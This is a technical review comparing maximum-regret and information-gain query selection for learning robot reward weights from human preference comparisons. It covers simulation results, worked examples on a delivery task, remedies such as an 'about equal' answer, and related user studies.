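Three simulation studies have compared maximum regret with information gain. The first, by Wilde and colleagues in 2020, favoured maximum regret. Two studies in 2021 found a smaller advantage or none. Wilde and colleagues ran one of them with Bıyık and Sadigh, who had helped to develop information gain, and Lindner and colleagues ran the other independently.

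### The original experiments

The 2020 paper covers three tasks. Driver simulates a car on a three-lane road and has four features: heading, lane keeping, speed and distance to the other car. Wilde and colleagues chose it because information gain had already performed well on it. Extended Driver adds features such as distance travelled, sideways movement, acceleration and the smallest distance to the other car. In Mobile, a robot crosses a mapped area, and there are 19 weights to learn.

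Each experiment ran 200 times, with ten questions per run. The simulated users' weights were random unit vectors, and their answers followed the logistic model. Some users had strange preferences, such as wanting the car not to follow the road.

| Task | Error in the weights | Path error with maximum regret | Path error with information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lower with information gain | Lower between questions 2 and 8 | Slightly lower at questions 9 and 10 |
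| Extended Driver | Little progress with either | Mean and median near 0 by question 8 | Median about 0.05 after question 10 |
| Mobile | Equally poor with both | Near 0 in almost all runs after question 5 | Median 0 at question 8, but mean about 0.15 |

In Driver, information gain learned the weights better than maximum regret, but the final trajectories were about equally good. In Extended Driver, information gain was ahead at first, but maximum regret overtook it at the fourth question. By the eighth, three quarters of the maximum-regret runs were very close to the best trajectory. Information gain made little progress after the sixth question, and in the worst quarter of its runs, the path error was still as high as 0.2 at the end. Wilde and colleagues suspect that information gain was converging to a local optimum.

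The gap was widest in Mobile. With maximum regret, a few outliers kept the mean path error at about 0.05 after five questions, but nearly all the other runs had found the best path. The robot had at most 32 paths to choose from, and five error-free answers can single out one of 32, so maximum regret used its questions efficiently. It still learned the weights no better than information gain did.

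In the two driving tasks, information gain chose from random trajectories, as in its original program, whereas maximum regret chose from trajectories that were each the best for some sampled weights. Many random trajectories are ones that nobody would want, so better candidates alone could have given maximum regret an advantage. To check this, Wilde and colleagues also ran information gain on the sampled best trajectories. They say in a footnote that the results did not change, but give no figures. In Mobile, information gain performed very poorly with random paths, so they gave both criteria the same paths. Maximum regret still had its largest advantage in this task.

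The response models also differed. Maximum regret used the fixed-$p$ model, while the simulated users followed the logistic model that information gain was designed for, which should have helped information gain, if anything. But the simulated users in the driving tasks answered maximum-regret questions correctly more often, which would have helped maximum regret. In Mobile they almost never answered incorrectly under either criterion, so wrong answers cannot explain the gap there.

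### Ten features and a shared set of trajectories

The 2021 simulation was a more tightly controlled comparison. All methods chose from the same 200 trajectories, each the best for some random weights, and used the same model of the user. The task was again the simulated car, but with ten features. The six new ones measured jerk, distance travelled, the smallest distance to the other car, and whether the car ended in the left, middle or right lane. Wilde and colleagues drew 71 sets of user weights and combined each with four values of the saturation parameter, which sets how readily a person moves the slider all the way. This gave 284 runs of 20 questions for each method.

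The simulated users answered either with the slider or by choosing among three options: the first trajectory, the second, or "about equal". The three-option version served as the baseline because it did slightly better than a plain two-option choice. A third selection method chose questions at random.

After 20 slider answers, the average alignment was 0.86 for information gain, 0.76 for maximum regret and 0.75 for random questions. With three-option answers, the averages were 0.77, 0.67 and 0.64. Maximum regret was thus barely better than random questions at learning the weights. However, with the slider, both active criteria reached a relative reward of 1, meaning the car drove as well as it could for the simulated user, while random questions reached 0.97. With three-option answers, the relative reward was about 0.97 for both active criteria and 0.94 for random questions.

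Those figures come from the text of the paper. A table in its appendix also covers earlier stages, and some of its final values differ slightly:

| Criterion | Answers | Relative reward after 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Alignment after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Slider | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Maximum regret | Slider | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Random | Slider | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
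| Information gain | Three options | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Maximum regret | Three options | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Random | Three options | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The text and the table differ on whether maximum regret or random selection had higher alignment when users answered with the slider, but the two methods are close in both. The table also shows that the main advantage of maximum regret was speed. After five slider answers, its trajectories earned 96% of the available reward, compared with 92% for information gain, and then the gap closed. With three-option answers, which are closer to ordinary comparisons, maximum regret was slightly ahead after five questions, level after ten and slightly behind after 20.

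The paper's significance tests compare the slider with the three options, not the criteria with each other. The standard deviations in the table allow a rough check, treating the 71 sets of weights as independent users. Maximum regret's lead after five slider answers is about 2.4 standard errors, and information gain's lead after 20 three-option answers is about 2.3. Both differences are probably real but small. They are also hard to measure because the task was easy. The robot earned about half of the available reward before any questions, and random questions alone raised this to between 93% and 99%.

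Wilde and colleagues ran additional simulations, with 160 runs per method, to measure how well the learned weights predicted answers to randomly chosen questions. At low noise, information gain made the best predictions, followed by random question selection and then maximum regret. They explain that maximum regret concentrates on trajectories that are nearly optimal for some user, so it learns little about the mediocre trajectories that appear in most random questions. When they tripled the noise, all three methods scored nearly the same, partly because the measure hardly penalises bad predictions when answers are very noisy.

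The pattern was similar in the four-feature driving task and in a simulated version of a drinks-serving robot with eight features. Every method learned much faster with four driving features than with ten.

### An independent test in the driving task

Lindner and colleagues included maximum regret as a baseline for their method, Information Directed Reward Learning, whose questions are about the difference in return between two plausible policies. They used the driving task with four features, drew 200 reward functions at random and computed the best policy for each. For every method, the candidate questions were all pairs of these policies. They repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds and measured alignment and regret, with regret defined as a difference in return.

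Their own method found better policies with fewer questions than any baseline, although its lead over information gain was small. Maximum regret did worse than in the 2020 paper. They show its results only as learning curves and give no numbers in the text or the appendix. They left volume removal out of the main comparison because it often got stuck, as Bıyık and colleagues had also found.

They could not trace the cause of the poor result, because Wilde and colleagues had not released the code for their 2020 experiments. The possible causes they name are the reward model, the environment and the way they computed the criterion, all of which differed from the original.

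Some rewards in the new experiments were negative, so Lindner and colleagues replaced the original ratio of rewards with a difference. The original team had suggested this change, so it was reasonable, but it alters which questions rank highest, partly because a difference grows with the length of the weight vectors. The random reward functions came from a Gaussian distribution, which produces vectors of different lengths. Among 200 such vectors with four weights each, the longest is typically about twice as long as the median. Two long vectors can therefore have a larger regret than two shorter ones whose relative weights differ more, unless their probabilities offset this.

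The response model was also new. Lindner and colleagues treat a comparison as a noisy measurement of the reward gap. For rewards between 0 and 1, the corresponding probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(\text{A}\mid Q,w)=\tfrac12\,\big(1+R_w(\xi_A)-R_w(\xi_B)\big).$$

In the delivery example, a person with the weights $w_1$ gets a reward of 0.9 from the fast route and 0.1 from the safe one. Under this model, that person would still choose the safe route 10% of the time. A Gaussian process then turned the answers into probabilities for the candidate rewards. Preliminary experiments with the fixed-$p$ model of the 2020 paper gave comparable results, so the response model is a less likely cause than the new regret measure or some other difference in the set-up.

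The independent test used Driver, the one task in which Wilde and colleagues had found no final advantage for maximum regret, so even an exact replication would probably have shown the two criteria performing similarly. The test gives reason to doubt how well maximum regret works in Driver, but it did not cover Extended Driver or Mobile, where the earlier results were stronger.

### Later benchmarks and related criteria

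Several later papers cite the 2020 results without repeating the comparison. Ellis and colleagues state that maximum regret finds the best trajectory faster than information gain, and *APReL* describes it as more data-efficient for that purpose. Neither paper reports its own results for the criterion, so these statements are not additional evidence. *CRED* also cites maximum regret but uses two other baselines. Merker and colleagues and *Subspace Inference* still used information gain in their 2026 experiments.

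The *CRED* experiments help show how much the candidate trajectories matter. Like maximum regret, CRED plans the best trajectory for each of several sampled weight vectors, but it then picks the pair with the largest information gain. It also redesigns the environment to make the question more informative. With ten simulated users in each of three tasks, the final correlations between the learned and true rewards were 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for moving a cup across a table and 0.906 for a delivery robot. All three were higher than for information gain with random trajectories in a fixed environment.

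Random trajectories did better when the environments also varied at random. In the delivery task, this was the only simple baseline that *CRED* did not beat. Its trajectories did not have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of features. The best trajectories for plausible weights are thus not always the best ones for learning the weights. However, *CRED*'s measure is a correlation over a grid of feature values and does not measure how well the robot would carry out the task.

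Other tests compare information gain with criteria that, like maximum regret, take behaviour into account. Lindner and colleagues had to leave maximum regret out of their larger tasks because it works only with comparisons of whole trajectories. In one of these tasks, a simulated robot moved along a corridor of 13 cells and had to stop at a goal. It learned a reward with 39 features from ratings of short clips. The table shows the average regret after 20 questions.

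| Selection method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Information Directed Reward Learning | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information gain | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |

Information gain did no better than random selection because its queries covered the entire corridor, including parts that had no bearing on the robot's next improvement. Lindner and colleagues' method first queried the area near the start, then areas further along as the robot learned to advance. It also took much longer, about 40 hours per run compared with two to three hours for the baselines. When they planned the candidate policies only once, at the beginning, the regret was still only 7.6 for the swimming robot and 12 for the four-legged one.

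The advantage was less consistent in eight standard robot simulations, where a neural network represented the reward and the robot learned from 1,400 comparisons of clips. The robot learned faster on average with the new method, which was clearly better in some tasks but did worse than choosing questions at random in a few.

Bajgar and colleagues, whose robot learned from demonstrations, also compared their criterion with information gain about the reward. On the grid with two starting points, their weighted criterion brought the true regret to zero by the 50th demonstration, while regret was higher with information gain. On the smaller grid, where the robot could start anywhere, the two criteria did about equally well at learning the reward and reducing regret. A robot with two starting points may never need to know the rewards in much of the grid, while one that can start anywhere needs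 to know most of them.

### What could explain the different results

Both studies by Wilde and colleagues show that maximum regret can find good trajectories while learning the weights poorly. Information gain learned the weights at least as well in both studies, and better in the four-feature and ten-feature driving tasks. The studies differ on how much worse the robot's behaviour is with information gain than with maximum regret.

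Wilde and colleagues attributed information gain's weaker results in 2020 to the number of features. This explanation is incomplete, because information gain did well with ten features in the 2021 simulation. After ten three-option answers, its trajectories lost an average of 5% of the available reward, similar to its median path error of 0.05 in Extended Driver. Maximum regret also lost 5% in 2021, but it had lost almost nothing in Extended Driver. The features and simulated users differed, and a mean is not directly comparable with a median, but the main change seems to be in how well maximum regret did.

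One possible reason is how regret was measured. The 2020 study used a ratio of rewards to select maximum-regret questions and evaluated the results by path error, which is also a ratio. The 2021 study selected questions by a difference in rewards but evaluated the results by relative reward, a ratio that gives a loss more weight when the best trajectory has a low reward. Its selection criterion therefore differed slightly from its evaluation measure. Lindner and colleagues used differences for both, so this mismatch cannot explain their result.

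The advantage of behaviour-based criteria over information gain probably depends more on how many features matter for the best trajectory than on the total number of features. In Mobile, most of the 19 weights concern areas irrelevant to any one route. The corridor task is similar, because each feature belongs to a single cell. In such tasks, information gain can use many questions to learn weights that would not change the plan, and behaviour-based criteria had their largest advantages there. The driving features, such as speed and lane keeping, affect almost every trajectory, so an answer that improves the estimate of their weights is likely to improve the trajectory too.

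The ranking of the criteria also depends on the number of questions. In Driver, maximum regret led from the second question to the eighth and then fell slightly behind. The 2021 simulation with three-option answers shows a similar reversal between five and 20 questions. In Extended Driver, by contrast, information gain led at first. Even with the same task and users, a study that stops after five questions could reach a different conclusion from one that continues to 20.

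All three studies also measured the robot's behaviour in the same scenario that the questions were about. This suits maximum regret, which ignores any weight that makes no difference in that scenario. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which has the same focus, may not be the best choice for learning a reward that carries over to other environments. In Mobile, where maximum regret had its clearest success, a low path error on one route did not predict a low error on another. A robot that learned one route in five questions might therefore need new questions for the next.

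## Questions that teach little or are hard to answer

The maximum-regret score has no term for how easy a question is to answer. Wilde and colleagues still expected its questions to be easy, because two trajectories with a large symmetric regret differ a lot in reward. They tested this claim in 2020 and repeated it in 2021. For the test, they used the logistic response model to calculate the probability that the simulated user would choose the trajectory with the higher reward. The table shows that probability, averaged over ten questions.

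| Task | Maximum regret | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Extended Driver | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mobile | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The difference in Driver is substantial, because a person who is right 94% of the time can supply up to 0.67 bits per answer, while one who is right 84% of the time can supply at most 0.37. Both criteria began with an easy question. The information-gain questions then became harder, while the maximum-regret questions stayed easy except for dips in the average at questions 4, 8 and 10. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the two trajectories were very similar at those points because learning was close to convergence.

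The delivery example shows how this happens. Its routes are the fast F, the safe S and the middle M, and its four hypotheses run from $w_1$, with most weight on speed, to $w_4$, with most weight on clearance from people. If the person prefers F to S, the robot next asks them to compare F and M. A person with the weights $w_2$ gets only 0.07 more reward from M than from F. With rewards multiplied by ten, the logistic model predicts that this person will wrongly choose F a third of the time.

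The advantage in the driving tasks may come partly from the candidate trajectories, because two trajectories that are each the best for some weights probably differ more in reward than the random trajectories used with information gain. In Mobile, where both criteria were applied to the same paths, the questions were equally easy.

### People who fit neither hypothesis

The person answering a question may have neither of the two weight vectors behind it. Let $L_A$ be what someone with the weights $w_A$ would lose by getting trajectory B, and let $L_B$ be what someone with the weights $w_B$ would lose by getting trajectory A. For weights between the two, $w_t = (1-t)\,w_A + t\,w_B$, the reward of A minus the reward of B is

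$$(1-t)\,L_A - t\,L_B.$$

This is zero at $t = L_A/(L_A+L_B)$. Because the reward is linear, every maximum-regret question has some people who are indifferent between its two options, and their weights lie between those of the two hypotheses. Wilde and colleagues do not discuss this.

For F and S, the hypotheses are $w_1$ and $w_4$, both losses are 0.8, and the indifferent person has weights (0.5, 0.5). F and S each give this person a reward of 0.5. M would give 0.75, but the robot does not show it. If forced to choose between F and S, this person would pick at random, and the robot could not learn from either answer that they would prefer a compromise.

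The two routes are hard to rank even though they look nothing alike. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) point out in *DAPPER*, a study of teaching a four-legged robot to walk from comparisons, that people struggle to rank two options that are equally good or equally bad, even if they can easily tell them apart. They showed five people a reference video of the desired posture and 105 pairs of candidate videos. For each pair, participants said which candidate was closer to the reference, or that they could not decide. The pairs varied in how much closer one candidate was than the other, in body height and tilt combined.

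When the two candidates were almost equally close to the ideal, participants could not decide in about 60% of cases. They always decided once the difference exceeded 0.4, which is about 70% of the largest difference the test postures allowed. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. The researchers had told them what the ideal was, so the test doesn't show how well people judge options against their own preferences.

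In the delivery example, the question about F and S is still the easiest of the three on average. Suppose people's weights on speed are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two weights sum to 1, and rewards are again multiplied by ten. The logistic model then predicts correct answers 93% of the time for F and S, 88% for M and S, and 86% for F and M. Large regret therefore does make the question easy for most people here, but not for those who want a compromise, and a high average can hide these exceptions.

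### Answers that the robot could have predicted

If nearly every hypothesis predicts the same answer to a question, most people will find it easy, but their answers will hardly change the posterior. The ease figures from the 2020 simulations can't distinguish these questions from useful ones.

The maximum-regret score does not guard against predictable answers because it considers only the two hypotheses behind a pair. If the robot starts with 200 equally probable hypotheses, every pair's score contains the same factor of 1/40,000, so a trajectory that is best for only one hypothesis counts as much as a trajectory that is best for 100. If the former is in the pair with the largest symmetric regret, the robot asks about that pair first.

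If the other 199 hypotheses all predict the same answer and the person never errs, the question is expected to yield

$$h\!\left(\tfrac{1}{200}\right) \approx 0.045 \text{ bits},$$

compared with one bit for a question that divides the hypotheses equally. If the person is right 85% of the time, the two figures are 0.009 and 0.39 bits.

A robot designed to avoid the worst case may still have good reason to ask, because a single question could prevent a serious loss for the one person in 200. How large that loss must be to justify the question depends on the robot's goal. If one question could prevent a loss of $L$ under one hypothesis in 200, and another could prevent a loss of $\ell$ under half of them, the expected savings without errors are $L/200$ and $\ell/2$. A robot that minimises average regret should therefore ask about the rare case only if $L$ is more than 100 times $\ell$. At the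 start, the maximum-regret score favours the rare-case question whenever its symmetric regret is larger.

The worst-case argument is weaker when people make mistakes. With $p = 0.85$, an answer that favours the rare hypothesis multiplies its odds by $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.67$. The odds start at 1 to 199, so the person would have to give four such answers in a row before the rare hypothesis became more likely than all the others together. Protecting this person would therefore take at least four questions from a budget of ten.

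### Asking the same question again

Whether the robot repeats its first question depends on two symmetric regrets and on $p$. Wilde and colleagues do not give a condition for this, but one follows from their score. If all hypotheses are equally probable at the start, the first question compares the pair with the largest symmetric regret, $S^{*}$. After the answer, that pair scores $p(1-p)\,S^{*}$, up to a common factor, because the answer supports one of its hypotheses and contradicts the other.

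Only a pair in which both hypotheses agree with the answer can overtake it. If $S_{\text{win}}$ is the largest symmetric regret among such pairs, the best of them scores $p^2 S_{\text{win}}$. The robot therefore asks the same question again if

$$\frac{S^{*}}{S_{\text{win}}} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the delivery example, $S^{*}$ is 1.6. If the person prefers F, the largest symmetric regret among the remaining plausible pairs is 0.315, between $w_1$ and $w_3$, so the ratio is 5.08. With $p = 0.85$ the limit is 5.67, so the robot moves on to F and M. With $p = 0.8$ the limit is 4, so it asks about F and S again. If the person prefers S, only $w_4$ is consistent with the answer, so $S_{\text{win}}$ is zero and the robot repeats the question whatever $p$ is.

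This can make the robot keep asking an indifferent person the same question. Suppose someone with the weights (0.5, 0.5) picks F or S at random each time and $p$ is 0.85. The robot moves on only once the answers "F" outnumber the answers "S". In about 25% of cases, this does not happen in time, and all ten questions are about F and S. In about 21% of all cases, the robot ends up taking S, and the person loses a third of the available reward. If the person says "S" first and keeps giving that answer, the robot asks the same question ten times and always takes S.

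The example exaggerates the danger because it has only four hypotheses, and M is not the best route under any of those that favour S over F. If the hypotheses evenly covered all non-negative weights that sum to 1, $S^{*}$ would be 2.0. $S_{\text{win}}$ would be about 0.45 after the answer "F" and 0.55 after "S", giving ratios of 4.4 and 3.6. Both are below 5.67, so a robot that assumes $p = 0.85$ would show M in its second question after either answer. Gaps in the sample are harder to avoid with 19 features, where 200 random vectors cover the weight space thinly.

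Repeating a question can help correct a slip if people's errors are independent. When two hypotheses are equally probable and $p$ is 0.85, one answer raises the probability of the hypothesis it favors to 85%, two identical answers raise it to 97%, and three raise it to 99.5%. *APReL* and Ellis and colleagues also assume that answers are independent, given the person's weights.

However, the cause of an error often persists. If the person is reacting to motor noise that no feature measures, or has misunderstood one of the videos, the second answer will probably be the same as the first. It then adds no new evidence, but the robot's confidence still rises from 85% to 97%. A different question about the same trade-off would be a better check.

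### Whole trajectories and new tasks

Maximum-regret questions compare complete trajectories, which usually differ in several features at once. Merker and colleagues argue that people can't attend to everything at the same time. They give each feature $l$ its own coefficient $\beta_l$ in the response model, so that the person compares

$$\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \Phi_l(\xi_A) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \Phi_l(\xi_B).$$

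A coefficient of zero means that the person ignores the feature, which can reverse their answer. Someone with the weights $w_4$ cares far more about clearance than about speed, but if they attend only to speed, they will choose F. A robot that assumes full attention would take that choice as evidence against $w_4$.

Merker and colleagues have the robot use earlier demonstrations to identify the features it is unsure about, then name them and ask the person to focus on them. The robot also starts with a prior that is confident about the features the person demonstrated well, flat for those the person neglected, and close to zero for irrelevant ones. In simulation, this prior improved on the standard approach by up to 30.8% with few questions. They chose queries by information gain, which can favor pairs that differ mainly in the uncertain features. Maximum regret is more restricted because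 each of its two trajectories must be the best for some complete weight vector.

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a question's cost from its information gain, which can serve a similar purpose. In one of their experiments, the cost was low when the two trajectories differed much more in one feature than in any other. Such a question may be easier to interpret, and the answer gives clearer information about that feature's weight.

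Maximum-regret questions can also teach too little for a new task. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a bound on regret for one set of possible outcomes does not generally apply to another set, while a good estimate of the weights does. It also describes a case in which low regret guarantees accurate weights. Suppose the features of the possible outcomes cover every direction that the weights can have, all with length 1. The best outcome for the weights $u$ is then $u$ itself, and the regret of an estimate $\hat u$ is

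$$u\cdot u - u\cdot\hat u = \tfrac12\,\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2.$$

A regret below $\varepsilon^2/2$ therefore means that the estimate is within a distance of $\varepsilon$ of the true weights.

Under the same assumption of a rich set of outcomes, the symmetric regret of two hypotheses equals the squared distance between their weights, so the maximum-regret criterion would select plausible weight vectors that are far apart. A difference between weights does not affect regret only when the available trajectories make it irrelevant. A robot that has to reuse its reward could therefore ask about several scenes instead of one. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* does this with imagined scenes, and reports that the learned rewards generalise well across grid worlds and street maps. Its queries do not use regret, so it is an open question whether maximum-regret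 selection would benefit as much from using several scenes.

### An "about equal" answer

The most direct help for an indifferent person is a third answer. Wilde and colleagues left this option to future work in 2020, but Bıyık and colleagues had already built it into the logistic model. They add a parameter $\delta$, the smallest difference in reward that the person notices:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\delta + R(\xi_B)-R(\xi_A)}},\qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(\text{A})\,P(\text{B}).$$

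With $\delta = 0$, the answer "about equal" has zero probability, which leaves the ordinary logistic model. With $\delta = 1$, a person who is exactly indifferent says "about equal" 46% of the time and chooses each trajectory 27% of the time.

In the delivery example, the third answer, "about equal", is very informative. If rewards are multiplied by ten and $\delta$ is 1, giving this answer to the question about F and S raises the probability of $w_3$ from 25% to 90% and lowers that of $w_2$ to 10%. The probabilities of $w_1$ and $w_4$ fall to almost zero. M is the best route under both $w_2$ and $w_3$, so the robot has found the right route without having shown it.

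Bıyık and colleagues tested the "about equal" option with simulated users. In the Driver task with questions chosen by information gain, the average number of wrong answers per run fell from 3.5 to 1.7, while users said "about equal" nine times. Errors fell by only 1.8, so most of the "about equal" answers must have replaced choices that would have been correct. The robot still learned faster, partly because an "about equal" answer is also evidence. When the researchers discarded these answers, learning slowed down in three of four tasks. The option also helped when each user had a different $\delta$ that the robot did not know.

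There is less evidence about maximum regret, because Wilde and colleagues gave no separate figures for two-option answers in their 2021 simulation. Their response model rounds a slider position to "A", "B" or "about equal". Without noise and with the saturation parameter at 1, a person with the weights $w_2$ would answer "F" to the question about F and S, and a person with the weights $w_3$ would answer "about equal". Adding the "about equal" option can therefore separate hypotheses that a choice between only F and S cannot.

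### Changing the score or the posterior

Other remedies leave the person's options as they are and change how the robot picks its next question. The table shows several of them applied to the delivery example, after the first question about F and S. These are calculations for one small example, not experimental results. Unless otherwise noted, they use four hypotheses and $p = 0.85$.

| Method | Next question after "F" | Next question after "S" |
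|---|---|---|
| Original rule | F or M | F or S again |
| Original rule, hypotheses covering all weights evenly | F or M | M or S |
| Logistic posterior, rewards multiplied by ten | F or M | M or S |
| No pair of trajectories twice | F or M | M or S |
| Probabilities added up for each best trajectory | F or M | F or S again |

A logistic posterior helps because it doesn't count the answer "S" equally against $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, as the fixed-$p$ model does. The answer leaves $w_3$ with a probability of 21% and nearly eliminates $w_1$. Confusing $w_3$ with $w_4$ is then the most important remaining mistake, so the robot asks about M and S. This choice depends on the assumed reliability. Without the factor of ten, the answers would be so noisy that the robot would ask about F and S again.

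The score can also include the response model, as it does in information gain and in the general criterion of Ellis and colleagues. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization (2026)* attributes part of information gain's success to separating what the robot doesn't know from what the person can't say reliably. In its simulations, reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10% took 958 answers with random questions, 563 with information gain, and 413 with Boundary Lookahead, a rule whose score includes information gain.

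Much of that effort went into near ties. When the test left out pairs with a reward difference below 0.08, Boundary Lookahead reached the same error after about 50 questions. A robot that needs only one good trajectory can often ignore such small differences.

Including a response model in the score does not always change which question the robot asks. In the delivery example with logistic answers and rewards multiplied by ten, minimising expected regret favours asking about M and S. But if the robot minimises the average symmetric regret between two hypotheses drawn after the answer, F and S is still the better question, leaving a regret of 0.13 compared with 0.15 for M and S. The robot would therefore still ask the indifferent person about F and S first.

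Forbidding repeated questions is simpler. In Kadokawa and colleagues' *DAPPER*, the robot never shows the same pair of policies twice. For maximum regret, the ban should apply to pairs of trajectories, because different pairs of hypotheses can produce the same question. In the delivery example, pairing $w_4$ with either $w_2$ or $w_3$ leads to a comparison of M and S.

In continuous spaces, a ban on repeated questions would still let the robot ask about a nearly identical pair. *APReL* addresses a similar problem when it selects several questions at once, because the highest-scoring ones tend to be so alike that answering one makes the others redundant. One of its methods finds the two most similar questions among the best candidates, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats this until the desired number remain. The same filter could compare new questions with those already asked.

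Kadokawa and colleagues also train a neural network to predict which pairs people will be able to rank, using earlier "can't decide" answers as examples. In simulations where users needed a large difference to decide, a version of the method that did not reward the robot for learning distinguishable policies needed more than three times as many questions. But those experiments allowed up to 2,000 questions. Ten answers would be far too few to train such a network.

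For predictable answers, a better remedy is to add up the probabilities of all hypotheses that share a best trajectory. If $\Omega_A$ and $\Omega_B$ are the sets of hypotheses for which $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are best, the new score is

$$\sum_{w\in\Omega_A}\sum_{w'\in\Omega_B} P(w)\,P(w')\,S(w,w').$$

This is the two trajectories' total contribution to the expected regret between two random draws from the posterior, whereas the original score counts only the largest single term. With 200 hypotheses, a trajectory that is best for 100 of them now has 100 times the weight of one that is best for only one, if their regrets are similar. The rare trajectory ranks first only if its regret is correspondingly larger, which is close to what minimising average regret would require.

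The sum also makes some repetitions less likely. After the answer "F" in the delivery example, the score for F and M rises from 0.031 to 0.049, while the score for F and S stays at 0.028. The robot would then repeat its first question only if $p$ were below about 0.76, rather than below 0.84. After the answer "S", it would still repeat the question, as the table shows, because $w_4$ is the only hypothesis that agrees with that answer.

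Neither study of maximum regret by Wilde and colleagues tests this version. In a continuous space, hardly any two hypotheses favour exactly the same trajectory, so the robot would first have to group hypotheses with similar trajectories. The sum also protects people with rare preferences less and depends more on the starting probabilities. If 100 of the 200 hypotheses favour a trajectory only because of how the robot sampled them, the new score will overrate questions about that trajectory.

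## Studies with people

No published study appears to have tested maximum-regret query selection with people. Wilde and colleagues used only simulated users in 2020 and named a user study as future work. In 2021 they ran two studies with people, but the robot chose its questions by information gain or at random, and they used maximum regret only in simulations.

Two older studies are closely related. Wilde's doctoral thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, describes a user study of an earlier method that assumed error-free answers. The robot showed each person the path they had last preferred beside a path that was best for other weights consistent with their answers. Nearly all users accepted alternatives to the path that followed their original rules, and the robot's performance improved substantially. Like maximum-regret selection, the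 earlier method compared paths that were each best for some weights, but it did not choose the pairs by regret.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, studied 40 people using software that helps students find rental accommodation. The software chose its recommendations by minimax regret, and the study examined whether people understood and accepted that rule. The study did not involve robots or trajectories.

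The other studies with people compared different things. In the largest, from *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), people taught a simulated robot to set a table.

| Study | Participants | Questions per condition | What it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019 | 15 in simulations, 12 with a robot | 15 | Information gain and volume removal |
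| Wilde and colleagues, 2021, first study | 18 | 10 | Information gain and random questions; slider and three options |
| Wilde and colleagues, 2021, second study | 14 | 10 | Slider and three options, both with information gain |
| *CRED* | 25 | 6 per task | Three ways of producing the trajectories |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 | 10 per task | Two priors, with and without explanations, all with information gain |
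| Mirenzi and Admoni | 101 | 8 rounds of teaching | Ways for the robot to tell its teacher what it has learned |

### Volume removal and information gain

In the 2019 study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people answered questions about the simulated car and about Tosser, a simulated robot that throws a capsule-shaped object into baskets. Another test, with 12 participants, used Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which had to reach for a target among obstacles. The researchers first asked participants to rank the features, described in plain language, so that their answers would be more consistent. Participants then chose between two trajectories 30 times. Each criterion supplied 15 of the pairs. The pairs appeared in random order, and participants did not know which criterion a pair came from.

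After every choice, participants rated how easy it had been on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two trajectories apart. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs per person that participants could not tell apart, while information gain rarely did, and this difference was statistically significant in both simulations.

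At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants compared a trajectory planned from the answers to information-gain queries with one planned from the answers to volume-removal queries. They significantly preferred the information-gain trajectory (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this step for the Fetch robot because planning its best trajectory would have taken too long.

The study was a hard test for volume removal because it searched a list of 500,000 random pairs for both criteria. This search could find the nearly identical pairs that volume removal's original local optimiser often missed. Maximum regret does not favour such pairs, but people could still find its questions harder than those chosen by information gain.

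### Random questions and the slider

In the 2021 studies by Wilde and colleagues, participants trained a Fetch robot to bring a customer a drink. They took part online because of the pandemic and watched pairs of videos from a set of 120 trajectories. The trajectories differed in the drink, the orientation of a pan in front of the robot, whether the drink passed over or behind the pan, the maximum height and the speed. Before answering the questions, participants passed a short quiz about the interface and wrote down their preferences for each factor.

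Everyone answered ten questions per condition, with either the slider or the three options. After each set of ten, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the best trajectory for the learned weights fitted their preferences. They also answered ten random validation questions with the slider, which the robot did not learn from. The researchers computed how probable the learned model had considered these answers:

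$$\log P(D_{\text{val}}\mid D)=\log \mathbb{E}_{w\mid D}\big[P(D_{\text{val}}\mid w)\big],$$

where $D$ stands for the training answers and $D_{\text{val}}$ for the validation answers. A model that considered all 21 slider positions equally likely would score $10\ln(1/21)\approx-30.4$. Higher scores mean better predictions.

With the slider, choosing questions by information gain led to better predictions than choosing them at random. The slider also led to better predictions than the three options with both methods (p < 0.001 in each comparison). Because the validation answers also came from the slider, they may have favoured models trained on slider answers.

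The ratings of the final trajectories showed smaller differences. Participants rated trajectories from information gain higher than those from random questions (p ≈ 0.05). The researchers fitted normal distributions to the ratings and estimated that information gain was 1.95 times as likely as random questions to get the better rating. The slider's advantage in prediction did not carry over to the ratings. Compared with three-option answers, the slider's trajectories scored slightly lower with random questions and slightly higher with information gain, but neither difference was significant.

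Participants found the three options slightly but consistently easier than the slider (p < 0.01), and did not find the slider significantly more expressive. Wilde and colleagues suspect that their model of slider answers may be inaccurate, because the noise level seemed high in pilot trials. The simulated slider results, in which maximum regret did well, may therefore not carry over to people.

### What makes questions easier to answer

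The candidate trajectories can matter as much as the criterion that selects among them. *CRED* redesigned the scenes and used information gain to choose among trajectories that were each best for a plausible set of reward weights. In its study, 25 people from a university campus answered questions about moving a cup across a table and delivering food through a street network. They saw the trajectories as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene.

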